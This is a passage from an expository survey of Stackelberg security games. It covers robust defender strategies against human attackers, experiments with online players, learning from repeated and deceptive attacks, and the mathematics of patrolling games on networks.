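The drawback is the sharp cut-off at δ. An attacker whose mistake costs him slightly more than 0.5 may attack target 4, where the defender would get −4.51. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, designed MATCH to avoid this. It limits the defender's loss from any mistake to a multiple β of what the mistake costs the attacker. If t\* is his best target, MATCH requires for every other target t with less than full cover that

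$$U_d(t^*)-U_d(t)\le\beta\,\bigl(U_a(t^*)-U_a(t)\bigr)$$

and maximises $U_d(t^*)$ under this condition. With β = 1, a mistake that costs him 0.1 can't cost her more than 0.1. At β = 0, the defender gets the best guarantee available against an attack on any target, and when β is very large the method returns the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The table compares four plans for the four-target game. The last column gives the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses the target that is worst for her.

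| Plan | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Best-responding attacker | Quantal attacker, λ = 1 | Worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelled | 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | −0.50 | −2.08 | −4.67 |
| Safe against near-best replies, δ = 0.5 | 0.40, 0.38, 0.54, 0.69 | −0.60 | −1.83 | −4.51 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.26, 0.40, 0.53, 0.82 | −0.74 | −1.19 | −3.47 |
| Designed for quantal response, λ = 1 | 0.07, 0.46, 0.60, 0.87 | −0.93 | −1.08 | −3.04 |

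The levelled plan gets −0.50 only if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. MATCH comes close to the plan designed for a quantal attacker, although it uses no estimate of λ. Both plans move cover from target 1, where an attack does little harm, to target 4, where an attack does the most.

### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers tested these methods with an online game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight places, and the player chooses one to attack. Players see the rewards and penalties for both sides and the exact probability that each place has a guard. The experiments therefore test how people choose when they know the defender's strategy, and leave out the difficulty of discovering it.

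The leading method at first was BRQR ("Best Response to Quantal Response"), which computes the defender's best strategy against an attacker who follows the quantal response model. Rong Yang and others introduced it in 2011. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) followed with an extended study. BRQR did better against human players than earlier methods, but the experiments covered at most ten sets of payoffs.

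Pita and colleagues compared BRQR with MATCH on 104 sets of payoffs, with 363 people playing 8,823 games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants received $1.50 plus a bonus based on their results in a sample of their games. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the obvious best choice in two simple test games. MATCH did at least as well as BRQR in more than 90% of the settings, even though the researchers simply set its β to 1 and estimated BRQR's λ from earlier players. This result suggested that modelling the attacker might not be worth the effort.

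Nguyen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after changing the model. They first tested how well it predicted players' choices in 100 of the earlier games. The subjective-utility model's predictions did not differ significantly from players' actual choices in 51% of the games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs as two more terms lowered the figure to 44%.

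They then built a defence, SU-BRQR, on the subjective-utility model and tested it in new experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games in all. Each comparison below covers 22 sets of payoffs and counts the cases in which one method did significantly better than the other.

| Players and setting | Compared with | SU-BRQR better | No significant difference | SU-BRQR worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
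| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH with subjective utility and tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | DOBSS, which assumes perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

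The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. If one target was worth one point more than another, an expert was about 2.5 times as likely to choose it, and an online worker about 2.2 times as likely. Both groups were still far from always choosing the best target, which is why DOBSS, the algorithm behind the first airport system, did so poorly.

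These counts probably exaggerate how much the choice of method matters in a typical game, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately selected payoffs for which the methods recommended different coverage. In the four original payoff sets that Pita and colleagues tested, MATCH and BRQR had produced very similar strategies. The players also risked only a small bonus, and experiments like this cannot show how someone planning a real attack would choose.

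### Choosing between a fitted model and a robust method

The experiments support using a fitted model when the defender has data from similar attackers and similar games. SU-BRQR's advantage over MATCH shrank when the players were experts or the number of targets tripled. In the larger game, the advantage recovered after Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights from 388 new choices. MATCH is much faster to compute than BRQR, whose optimisation problem can have several local optima. Adding the fitted subjective utility improved MATCH too, so the two approaches can be combined.

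How the defender fits the model also matters. The standard procedure finds the parameters that best predict attacks and then computes the best coverage given those parameters. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) instead trains the model to improve the defender's payoff, so prediction errors matter only as much as they worsen coverage. On the data collected by Nguyen and colleagues, this usually worked better than the standard procedure, by up to 33% in games with eight targets. In those games, the standard procedure did better when there were fewer than ten training games. Defenders may also be able to learn about real attackers only from repeated attacks, which require other estimation methods.

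A model fitted to a whole population can hide differences between people. Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that attackers fall into distinct behavioural groups. If half the attackers are careful and half choose almost at random, a single λ describes neither half well.

Even an inaccurate model may be better than assuming perfect rationality. Rahman and colleagues computed a quantal strategy for λ = 2 on a 16-node network and tested it against 18 simulated attackers, many of whom didn't follow the quantal model. It beat the strong Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, roughly tied against two and lost narrowly against four. The losses came against attackers who usually or always chose one particular best response. The gains were modest, mostly well under one point in a game where the defender's payoff was around −78. In a version of the network with payoffs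 that made the tied targets differ more in value to the defender, assuming that the attacker would break ties in her favour overstated her payoff by about 17 points.

Monotone maximin is a compromise that Sinha and colleagues list among the robust methods. It assumes only that the attacker is never more likely to choose a worse target than a better one, and protects the defender against the most harmful behaviour consistent with that assumption. Quantal response with any λ satisfies the assumption, as do many other patterns of choice. In the four-target game, the plan designed for λ = 1 guarantees the defender at least −1.68 against all such attackers. The most harmful of these attackers ignores the payoffs and picks a target at random.

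## Learning about the attacker from repeated attacks

Levelling requires knowing the attacker's payoffs, and fitted models such as quantal response require data on how he chooses. A defender who has neither may be able to learn from the attacks. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) concede that this approach is questionable against terrorists but consider it reasonable for routine operations against, say, smugglers. A smuggler comes back, and each attempt shows which target he preferred under the coverage he faced.

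### Probing a single attacker

Suppose one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, and neither side gains or loses anything if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values A. If the guard is at A with probability x and otherwise at B, the attacker expects to gain 3(1 − x) from attacking A and x from attacking B. He therefore attacks A when x is below 3/4 and B when it is above.

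The defender can find this boundary by trial. If the attacker attacks A at x = 0.5 and B at x = 0.9, she tries 0.7 next, and each attack halves the remaining range. Starting from no knowledge, she can locate the boundary to within 0.001 after ten attacks. She can then keep x just below 3/4, so that he attacks A and she loses about 1/4 each time.

With more targets, the possible coverage vectors divide into response regions, one for each target the attacker might prefer. In 2009, Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala introduced a method for learning these regions by trying mixed strategies at random. The number of attacks it needs grows with the number of pure strategies, which is far too large in most security games.

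Blum and colleagues searched the coverage vectors instead. Each response region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the defender's payoff is linear within it. The defender learns from each attack whether the vector she tried lies in a given region. An existing algorithm can use this information to find the best point of a convex region, provided it starts from a point well inside.

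A target's region may be small and hard to hit by chance, so the defender finds starting points indirectly. She puts almost no cover on targets the attacker has never attacked and optimises over the others. If he attacks one of the nearly unguarded targets, she has found a point in that target's region. If he still ignores them, she could not have done better by luring him to one.

The method needs a number of attacks that grows roughly as $n^{6.5}$ for n targets. This growth is polynomial, but with 100 targets $n^{6.5}$ is 10¹³, before counting the other factors. The guarantee also assumes that no response region is vanishingly small. If the attacker chooses the one harmless target only under a single exact coverage vector, no feasible number of trials will find that vector.

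*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced the growth from $n^3$, the best earlier figure, to roughly $n$. Its algorithm, Clinch, relies on the same fact as levelling, that the defender's best coverage also minimizes the attacker's best payoff. If the attacker chooses target 4 when its coverage is 0.5, that target can't be worth more to him under the best coverage than it is now, so the best coverage must protect it with at least 0.5. Each attack therefore gives a lower limit on the best coverage of the target he chose.

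The table applies this reasoning to the four-target game, where the best coverage is 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67.

| Coverage tried | Target attacked | Lower limit learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 for target 4 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.80 | 3 | 0.40 for target 3 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 | 1 | 0.35 for target 1 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 | 2 | 0.20 for target 2 |

After four attacks, the limits add up to 1.45 of her two guards, so only 0.55 remains to be placed. Clinch always tries the centre of the remaining possibilities, so each answer typically rules out a large share of them.

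These methods count attacks but ignore the damage the attacks do. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) shows that an experiment may do more damage than the resulting knowledge is worth. Suppose the defender loses 1,000 if an attack on A succeeds and 1 if an attack on B does. The attacker gains 1 from a successful attack on B and either 1 or 2 from one on A, with equal probability. If she guards A two thirds of the time and B the rest, he attacks B in either case (assuming he breaks ties in her favour), and she loses 2/3 on average.

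The defender has to guard A less to find out which attacker she faces. If he gains 2 from attacking A, he attacks it and she loses at least 333. If he gains only 1, knowing this saves her 1/6 on each later attack. The experiment is worthwhile only if she expects at least about 2,000 more attacks.

### A changing sequence of attackers

A border agency faces many smugglers, who may want different things. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) models this situation by letting an adversary choose in advance any sequence of attackers from k known types. In each of T rounds, the defender chooses a coverage vector and the current attacker plays his best response to it.

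They measure her performance by regret, the difference between what she earned and what the best single coverage vector would have earned against the same attackers:

$$R_T=\max_{c}\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_d\bigl(b_t(c),c\bigr)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_d\bigl(b_t(c_t),c_t\bigr)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the coverage she used in round t, and $b_t(c)$ is the target that the attacker in that round would have chosen under coverage c. In the earlier example with attacker types A and B, the best coverage of target 1 was 1/2, which earned her an average of 2.25 per attack when the types were equally common. If she used 0.3 instead, both types would attack target 1 and she would average 0.85, so her regret after 100 attacks would be 140. This calculation accounts for type B attacking the other target under the better coverage.

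Balcan and colleagues proved guarantees for two kinds of feedback. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, her regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T\,n^2k\log(nk)}$$

and if she learns only which target he attacked, it is at most of the order of

$$T^{2/3}\,nk\,\log^{1/3}(nk)$$

In both cases, average regret per attack tends to zero as the number of attacks grows. With 100 times as many attacks, the bound on average regret shrinks by a factor of 10 under the first guarantee, but only 4.6 under the second.

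The method first reduces the infinitely many coverage vectors to a finite list, taken from the corners of the regions in which every type's response stays the same. It then chooses from the list at random, favouring vectors that would have done well in past rounds. If the defender knows an attacker's type, she can calculate how he would have responded to every vector on the list. If she sees only the target, she has to use some rounds to try test vectors and estimate how common each type is, so the second guarantee is weaker.

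The defender must know every possible type's payoffs in advance, but not which type will attack. Balcan and colleagues proved that if the types are unrestricted, regret can grow in proportion to the number of attacks, so her average regret may never approach zero. Their method also takes exponential time because the list is so long. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives an alternative whose average regret is at most $2\sqrt{k/T}$, whatever the number of targets. It is fast only if the defender can quickly compute her best commitment against a known mix of types, the Bayesian problem that Conitzer and Sandholm proved NP-hard.

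Attackers may also change in number and strength. An intruder who has taken over more computers can strike more servers at once, and a poacher may set more snares in some seasons than in others. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes to change arbitrarily from round to round.

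If the defender learns all of this after each round, their first algorithm has expected regret of at most

$$4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)T}$$

where C is the largest number of attackers in a round, F is the most targets that one attacker can strike, and K is the number of types. The algorithm computes the best coverage against past attackers after adding random noise to the record. Without the noise, attackers could predict her next move and exploit it, and her regret could grow in proportion to T.

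Their second algorithm needs only the total number of attacks on each target. The payoff of any coverage vector on its list is a weighted sum of the payoffs of a few basic ones, so a single round's result provides information about the whole list. Its regret also grows as $\sqrt{T}$, with a larger constant, while the regret of Balcan and colleagues' algorithm grows as $T^{2/3}$. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ growth in general, even with full feedback.

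With one attacker per round, three types and up to two targets each, the first guarantee limits total regret to $24\sqrt{T}$. For payoffs between −1 and 1 per target, that allows an average regret of 0.24 per round after 10,000 rounds. Reaching that many rounds would take 27 years of daily attacks, so the guarantee suits computer networks better than airports, although it is a worst-case limit and actual regret may be much lower. The defender still has to know each type's payoffs. The second algorithm's guarantee also requires the sequence of attackers to be fixed before play begins, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defender's actions.

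### Attackers who lie

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may choose targets to mislead her. The example with targets A and B, from Gan, Guo and colleagues' *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), shows what he can gain. If he acts as though A were worth 1 to him rather than 3, the defender finds the boundary at x = 1/2 and settles there. He keeps attacking A and gets 3/2 per attack instead of 3/4, while her loss rises from 1/4 to 1/2. She can't detect the lie, because an attacker who did value A at 1 could behave the same way.

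The attacker loses little by lying. If the defender tries x = 0.6 while she is learning, he has to attack B for a payoff of 0.6 when he could have had 1.2 from A. He recovers this loss with his first attack after she has settled on a strategy.

Gan and colleagues proved that in any security game of this kind, the attacker can do no better than to mislead the defender into playing her maximin strategy, the coverage that maximizes her worst-case payoff. If that strategy gives every target some cover but none full cover, he can mislead her in this way by pretending that the game is zero-sum. She could have computed the maximin strategy from her own payoffs, so she has learned nothing useful from the attacks.

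Thanh Nguyen and Haifeng Xu also studied lying attackers in security games in 2019. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues extended the analysis to Stackelberg games in general in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020). They proved that the follower can find false payoffs that are optimal, or as close to optimal as he likes, in polynomial time. In *The Art of Manipulation* (2022), Nguyen and Sinha studied an attacker who spreads the deception over several steps while the defender keeps learning.

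One countermeasure is for the defender to commit to a policy for responding to whatever she learns. Suppose the attacker values A at either 3 or 1, with equal probability. If he behaves as though it were 3, she guards A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. If he behaves as though it were 1, she uses 0.50 and 0.49. Leaving 0.01 unused makes an attacker who values A at 1 strictly prefer B. An attacker who values A at 3 would therefore have to attack B to pass as that type, and would get only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he gets by being honest.

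The defender loses 0.25 to the first type and 0.51 to the second, an average of 0.38. If she ignored the possibility of lying, she would lose 0.50 to both. With the policy, she therefore loses 0.01 more to an honest attacker of the second type and 0.25 less to the first. But if she reduced the coverage of B by 0.01 whatever she learned, leaving coverage of 0.75 and 0.24, the first type would switch to B and she would lose 0.76.

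Gan, Xu and colleagues proved in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard in ordinary Stackelberg games. The problem is easier in security games. For a finite list of attacker types, the algorithm in *Manipulating a Learning Defender* takes polynomial time to find the policy that guarantees the defender the largest share of the payoff it would get against an honest attacker. Under this policy, no type gains by lying.

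In random games, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception unless one of the possible types made the game zero-sum. When the researchers added such a type, every other type had one it could profit from imitating, and the policy made a large difference. If the list of types is infinite or unknown, they suggest steering the attacker randomly among his tied targets, with higher probabilities for those that are better for the defender. An attacker imitating another type then can't count on the choice of target that made the deception profitable.

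These models assume that the impostor keeps pretending in every attack. An attacker who needs only one success could build a false record and then strike the target he wanted all along. Policies designed for a long series of similar attacks do not protect against this.

A second countermeasure is to learn slowly. Haghtalab and colleagues suppose that the attacker values a payoff in the next round at only γ times the same payoff now, perhaps because he may not be around to collect it. If the defender waits D rounds before using what an attack has taught her, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie can gain him at most

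$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

The attacker won't give up more than this today to mislead the defender. He can still tell small lies, but Clinch can allow for them by setting each lower limit slightly lower.

The drawback is the delay. To rule out any lie that lowers the attacker's payoff by more than 0.01, their formula requires a delay of 70 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 922 rounds for a more patient attacker with γ = 0.99. The total regret grows roughly as $n\left(\log T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$, so the defender loses more against a more patient attacker. The method works best against attackers who soon move on, which may not describe a poacher who expects to hunt in the same park for years. The attacker also has to know that the defender is learning slowly, or he may lie anyway.

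### Records that show only some attacks

All these methods assume that the defender sees every attack. Rangers who look for poachers' snares record only the ones they find, and they find more where they patrol more. PAWS, a system for planning wildlife patrols, has to learn from records like these.

Suppose poachers set 60 snares in each of four areas, and rangers find them with probabilities equal to the coverage in the four-target game. The rangers record 30, 20, 30 and 40 snares. Area 4 appears to attract twice as much poaching as area 2, although both have the same number of snares.

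If the rangers then divide their patrols in proportion to the records, they get the same coverage they started with. This would happen with any starting coverage. If they had begun with 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, they would have found 48, 12, 24 and 36 snares, which would have seemed to justify that allocation just as well. As long as the poachers don't respond to the patrols, the rangers can't detect the mistake from the records.

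Dividing each count by the probability of finding a snare corrects the bias, but only if the rangers know that probability. If thick forest in area 2 hides half the snares from a patrol that passes them, the rangers find 10 rather than 20, and the corrected estimate is 30 instead of 60. The correction is also least reliable where patrols are rare. If an area has 20 snares and rangers find each with probability 0.05, they have a 36% chance of finding none and estimating zero. Finding one would make the estimate 20, and finding two would make it 40.

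Missing records are less of a problem when the defender probes a single attacker who always plays his best response. She can hold the coverage fixed until she finds an attack, which reveals his preferred target. But Blum and colleagues' procedure puts almost no coverage on targets that he seems to ignore. If she discovers attacks only through patrols, a target may look safe because nobody is there to find the snares. She therefore has to send some patrols to apparently quiet areas, which takes protection away from places where she already knows poachers are active.

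## Patrols on a network

In most of the games so far, an attack takes no time, and a guard is either at the target when it happens or not. But a guard on foot has to walk from room to room, and a thief needs time to take a painting off the wall. The guard can catch the thief by arriving before he has finished, so it matters when and in what order she visits the rooms, as well as how often.

Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, model patrolling as a zero-sum game on a network of n nodes, such as rooms or airport terminals, with edges joining neighbouring nodes. All nodes are worth the same. In each period, the patroller stays where she is or moves to a neighbouring node. The attacker, who can't see where she is, chooses one node and m consecutive periods in which to attack it. The patroller wins if she is at that node during any of those periods, and otherwise he wins.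 The value of the game is therefore the probability that she intercepts the attack when both sides play optimally.

The model also assumes that an attack will take place. Alpern and colleagues argue that this is less restrictive than it looks, because deterring an attack also depends on the probability of interception. To deter the attacker, the patroller must use that probability to reduce the attacker's expected gain below what he could get elsewhere.

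### Bounds that hold on every network

The value V of the game always satisfies

$$\frac1n\le V\le\frac mn$$

For the lower bound, the patroller picks a node at random and stays there for the whole shift. Wherever the attacker strikes, she is there with probability 1/n. For the upper bound, the attacker fixes a time and picks a node at random. The patroller can visit at most m different nodes in m periods, so she finds him with probability at most m/n.

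The patroller can reach the upper bound if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every node exactly once. She starts at a random point on the cycle and keeps going round. In any m consecutive periods she visits m different nodes, and each node is equally likely to be among them, so she intercepts any attack with probability m/n. If ten rooms form a ring and a theft takes three periods, the value is 3/10. If m is at least n, she intercepts every attack.

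Alpern and colleagues conclude that architects should give a building one such cycle if possible, but that adding doors to create a second doesn't increase the probability of interception.

A patroller can also divide a network into sectors and choose one at random for each shift. If the values of the sectors are V₁, V₂ and so on, she can guarantee

$$V\ge\frac{1}{1/V_1+1/V_2+\cdots}$$

Suppose a museum has one ring of four rooms and another of three, and m = 2. The value is 1/2 for the larger ring and 2/3 for the smaller one. If the patroller chooses the larger ring with probability 4/7 and the smaller one with probability 3/7, she intercepts an attack in either with probability 2/7. She could do no better by patrolling all seven rooms together, because 2/7 is the upper bound for seven rooms.

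### Attacks that exploit the network's shape

Many buildings have no Hamiltonian cycle, and in these the attacker can often do better than the upper bound suggests. His simplest general strategy, the uniform strategy, is to attack a random node at a random time.

In the diametrical strategy, the attacker chooses between the two nodes that are farthest apart, with equal probability, and attacks at a random time. If the nodes are D moves apart, the patroller can wait at one of them and win half the time. She can also walk back and forth between them, reaching each one every 2D periods and catching him with probability m/(2D). The value is therefore at most the larger of 1/2 and m/(2D). In a corridor of four rooms with m = 4, the general bound m/n is 1, which is uninformative. The end rooms are three moves apart, so the diametrical strategy lowers the bound to 4/6, or 2/3. The patroller achieves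 this by walking back and forth, so the value is 2/3.

In the independent strategy, the attacker finds a set of nodes so far apart that no patrol could intercept attacks on two of them in the same m periods. He fixes a time and attacks one of these nodes at random. If the set has I nodes, the patrol catches him with probability at most 1/I.

The patroller's covering strategy gives a matching lower bound. She looks for patrols that intercept every attack on every node they visit. If J such patrols together visit all the nodes, she picks one of them at random and wins with probability at least 1/J.

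*Optimizing Periodic Patrols against Short Attacks on the Line and Other Networks* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2018) gives an example with seven nodes in a line and attacks that last m = 2 periods. The attacker chooses among nodes 1, 3, 5 and 7 with equal probability, which limits the patroller's chance of catching the attack to 1/4. The patroller chooses one of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {6,7}, also with equal probability, and walks back and forth between its two nodes, which catches any attack on either of them. This guarantees her at least a 1/4 chance, so the value of the game is 1/4, a little below the general upper bound of 2/7.

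The two strategies don't always give the same number. In a triangle with m = 2, every pair of nodes is adjacent, so I = 1, but she needs two pairs to include all three nodes, so J = 2. This shows only that the value is between 1/2 and 1. Each node belongs to two of the three pairs, so if she picks a pair at random, she wins with probability 2/3. Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki proved that choosing pairs with suitable probabilities is optimal on any network when m = 2 and she repeats her patrol after an even number of periods.

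### Six nodes in a line

The length of the shift, T, can also affect the value. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki distinguish a one-off game, in which the attack has to fit within a single shift, from a periodic game, in which the patroller repeats the same route every T periods. Their example has six nodes in a line, with T = 5 and m = 3.

In the one-off game, an attack can occupy periods 1–3, 2–4 or 3–5. The attacker never needs to strike node 2. The only way to reach node 1 is through node 2, so a sensible patrol that catches an attack on node 1 would also catch one on node 2 at the same time. The same applies to nodes 5 and 6. His best strategy chooses with equal probability among eight attacks:

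- node 1 or node 6 in any of the three intervals, which gives six attacks
- node 3 or node 4 in periods 2–4, which gives two

No patrol catches more than three of these. If the patroller is at node 1 in period 3, she catches all three attacks there, but she can't be at node 3 in periods 2–4. If she leaves node 1 after period 2, she catches two attacks there and reaches node 3 in time to catch a third. If she leaves after period 1, she catches one at node 1 and then one each at nodes 3 and 4. The value is therefore at most 3/8.

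She can guarantee 3/8 with six patrols:

| Nodes visited in periods 1 to 5 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 1/4 |
| 4, 5, 6, 5, 4 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/8 |
| 5, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1/8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1/8 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/8 |

For example, the first and third patrols catch an attack on node 1 in periods 1–3, and their probabilities add up to 3/8. The patrols catch every other attack with a probability of at least 3/8.

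The attacker's timing matters here. He strikes the middle nodes only in the middle of the shift. If he had to spread his attacks on each node evenly over the three intervals, the patroller could catch him with probability 13/30.

The value falls from 3/8 (0.375) in the one-off game to 4/11 (about 0.364) in the periodic game. The patroller has fewer routes because she must finish at or next to the node where she started, so she can no longer walk from node 2 to node 6, for instance. The attacker has more choices because his attack can begin late in one round and finish early in the next. In the one-off game, all three possible intervals include period 3, so being at node 1 in that period protects it completely. In the periodic game, there are five intervals, and a single visit protects a node against only three of them.

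The attacker now picks his time at random. He strikes an end node with probability 7/11 and node 3 or 4 with probability 4/11. In her best reply, the patroller follows the pattern 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 or its mirror image from the other end of the line with probability 10/11, choosing the end and her starting point in the pattern at random. With probability 1/11, she walks back and forth between nodes 3 and 4. The first pattern catches 4 of the 10 possible attacks on end nodes and 3 of the 10 on middle nodes, and the second catches all 10 on middle nodes. She therefore catches an attack on an end node with probability 10/11 × 4/10 = 4/11, and one on a middle node with probability 10/11 × 3/10 + 1/11 = 4/11.

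A longer shift never helps the patroller in the one-off game, because it gives the attacker more times to choose from. If the shift lasts only three periods, she could walk either 1, 2, 3 or 4, 5, 6 with equal probability and catch him half the time.

### Roads and pipelines

A saboteur can attack a pipeline anywhere along its length. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) models an attacker who chooses any point on a network of total length μ and any time interval of length α. The patroller travels at speed 1 and wins if she passes that point during the attack. If the attacker picks a point at random, she can inspect a length of at most α during the attack, so the value of the game is at most α/μ. This bound corresponds to m/n in the earlier game.

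If she can drive along every road exactly once and return to her starting point, she reaches this limit by repeating that tour from a random start. She can also reach it on any network without dead ends, provided that an attack takes no longer than driving round the shortest loop. She follows a tour that uses every road twice and never turns back on itself. She has to go round a loop before returning to a point, so her two visits to it are at least α apart and never fall within the same attack. The tour has length 2μ, so a random start catches any attack with probability 2α/(2μ) = α/μ.

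Dead ends force her to turn round, which leaves the points near them poorly protected. She compensates by waiting for a time α at each one. With l dead ends, the tour takes 2μ + lα, and the value for sufficiently short attacks is

$$V=\frac{\alpha}{\mu+l\alpha/2}$$

Each dead end therefore has the same effect as adding α/2 to the length of the network. In an example from Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, a branching network has length 9 and five dead ends. The patroller catches an attack lasting 2 units of time with probability 1/7, compared with 2/9 on a network of the same length without dead ends. An attacker playing optimally strikes at one of the five dead ends with probability 5/7.

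For longer attacks, they solved the game on many tree-shaped networks and conjectured a formula for all trees. The game remains unsolved for long attacks on general networks with loops.

### When the attacker can see the patroller

All these results assume an attacker who can't see where the patroller is. In the 1970s, New York City assigned a uniformed police officer to every subway train, and at first the officers walked back and forth along the ten cars. Alpern and Katsikas (2019), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, point out that a mugger in an end car could attack as soon as the officer left. If the officer took one period to walk through each car, the mugger would have 17 periods before the officer came back.

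On a triangle with m = 2, a patroller who goes round from a random start catches a blind attacker with probability 2/3. An attacker who can watch her strikes the node she is just leaving. She spends the next two periods at the other nodes and returns in the third, when he has already gone, so she never catches him. She still visits every node a third of the time in both cases, so the coverage probabilities, which determined everything in the standard game, are not enough to determine the outcome here.

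Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, analyse this triangle for an attacker who knows her strategy and sees every move but can't predict her random choices. Suppose she chooses among all three nodes with probability 1/3 in every period, including the node where she already is. Whatever he has seen, she misses his node in each of the next two periods with probability 2/3, so she catches him with probability

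$$1-\left(\frac23\right)^2=\frac59$$

She can do better with a different pattern. Call the nodes A, B and C. In odd periods, she goes to A with probability p and to C otherwise. In even periods, she goes to B with probability p and to C otherwise. Any two consecutive periods include one chance to visit A and one to visit B, so she catches an attack on either with probability p. She catches an attack on C with probability 1 − p², because she has two chances to go there. The best p makes the two equal:

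$$p=1-p^2,\qquad p=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx0.618$$

Brázdil and colleagues state that this pattern is optimal. No patrol could guarantee more than 2/3, because the patroller makes only two visits in two periods. Her probabilities of visiting the three nodes therefore add up to at most 2, so at least one node has a probability of 2/3 or less.

The table compares four patrols of the triangle. The blind attacker knows the patrol's probabilities but sees nothing during the shift.

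| Patrol | Catches a blind attacker | Catches a watching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from a random start | 0.667 | 0 |
| Always move to one of the other two nodes at random | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Choose any node with probability 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Alternating pattern | 0.618 | 0.618 |

An attacker therefore gains very little by watching the patroller if she prepares for it, and in some networks he gains nothing. Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, are all adjacent and m = 2. The patroller can choose between A and B in odd periods and between C and D in even ones, with equal probability. She then catches any attack half the time, the most she could achieve against an attacker who could not watch her. Brázdil and colleagues suggest that such a network could represent a guard who watches several cameras on one screen and can switch freely among them.

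### Attackers who see only their own node

*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) models an attacker who can see the patroller only when she is at his location, as a mugger on the subway sees an officer only when they are in the same car. The patroller has a base from which she can reach any of n locations in one period. The attacker waits at one location, watches her come and go, and decides how long to wait after she leaves before attacking. The patroller knows her current location but doesn't remember her earlier ones.

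If she never pauses at the base, she visits one random location every two periods. With m = 2, she catches a blind attacker with probability 1/n. An attacker who watches her leave can wait until the second period of her absence, when she is certain to be at another location and can't reach him before he finishes.

She avoids this by sometimes staying at the base for an extra period. If she moves to each location with probability p, the attacker's best response is still to strike in the second period of her absence, and she catches him with probability

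$$\frac{(1-np)\,p}{1-p}$$

The fraction (1 − np)/(1 − p) is the probability that she is still at the base, given that she hasn't returned to the attacker's location, and p is the probability that she then chooses that location. With four locations, her best p is 0.134. When she is at the base, she stays there 46% of the time, and she catches the attacker with probability 0.07 instead of 0.25. As the number of locations grows, wearing a uniform reduces her probability of intercepting him by a factor approaching four.

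Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas conclude that patrollers probably wear uniforms to deter attacks, an effect the model leaves out. They also cite Lin's work on patrollers who circle a perimeter in a fixed direction, starting at random times, where uniforms do not help the attacker. The harm from uniforms therefore depends on the type of patrol. In their model it is large partly because the patroller moves at random with no memory.

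### Markov patrols

A patrol is Markovian if the probabilities for the next move depend only on the current node. The patroller therefore needs only one list of probabilities for each node. Robotics researchers have used such patrols widely.

Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2009), in *Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies*, treated a patrolling robot as the leader and an intruder who watches it as the follower. Earlier work had mostly dealt with simple layouts such as perimeters, but their method applied to any map. In *Patrolling security games* (2012), they showed that such games can't be reduced to the earlier security games, because the attacker can act while the defender is still carrying out her strategy.

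In *Adversarial Patrolling Games*, Vorobeychik, An and Tambe consider an attacker who sees the patroller's current location. Their example is a Coast Guard patrol, whose boats are easy to see. Like the impatient attackers in the previous section, this attacker discounts later gains, here by a factor δ per period. In each period the attacker can wait or attack any target, and an attack fails if the patroller is at that target in the next period.

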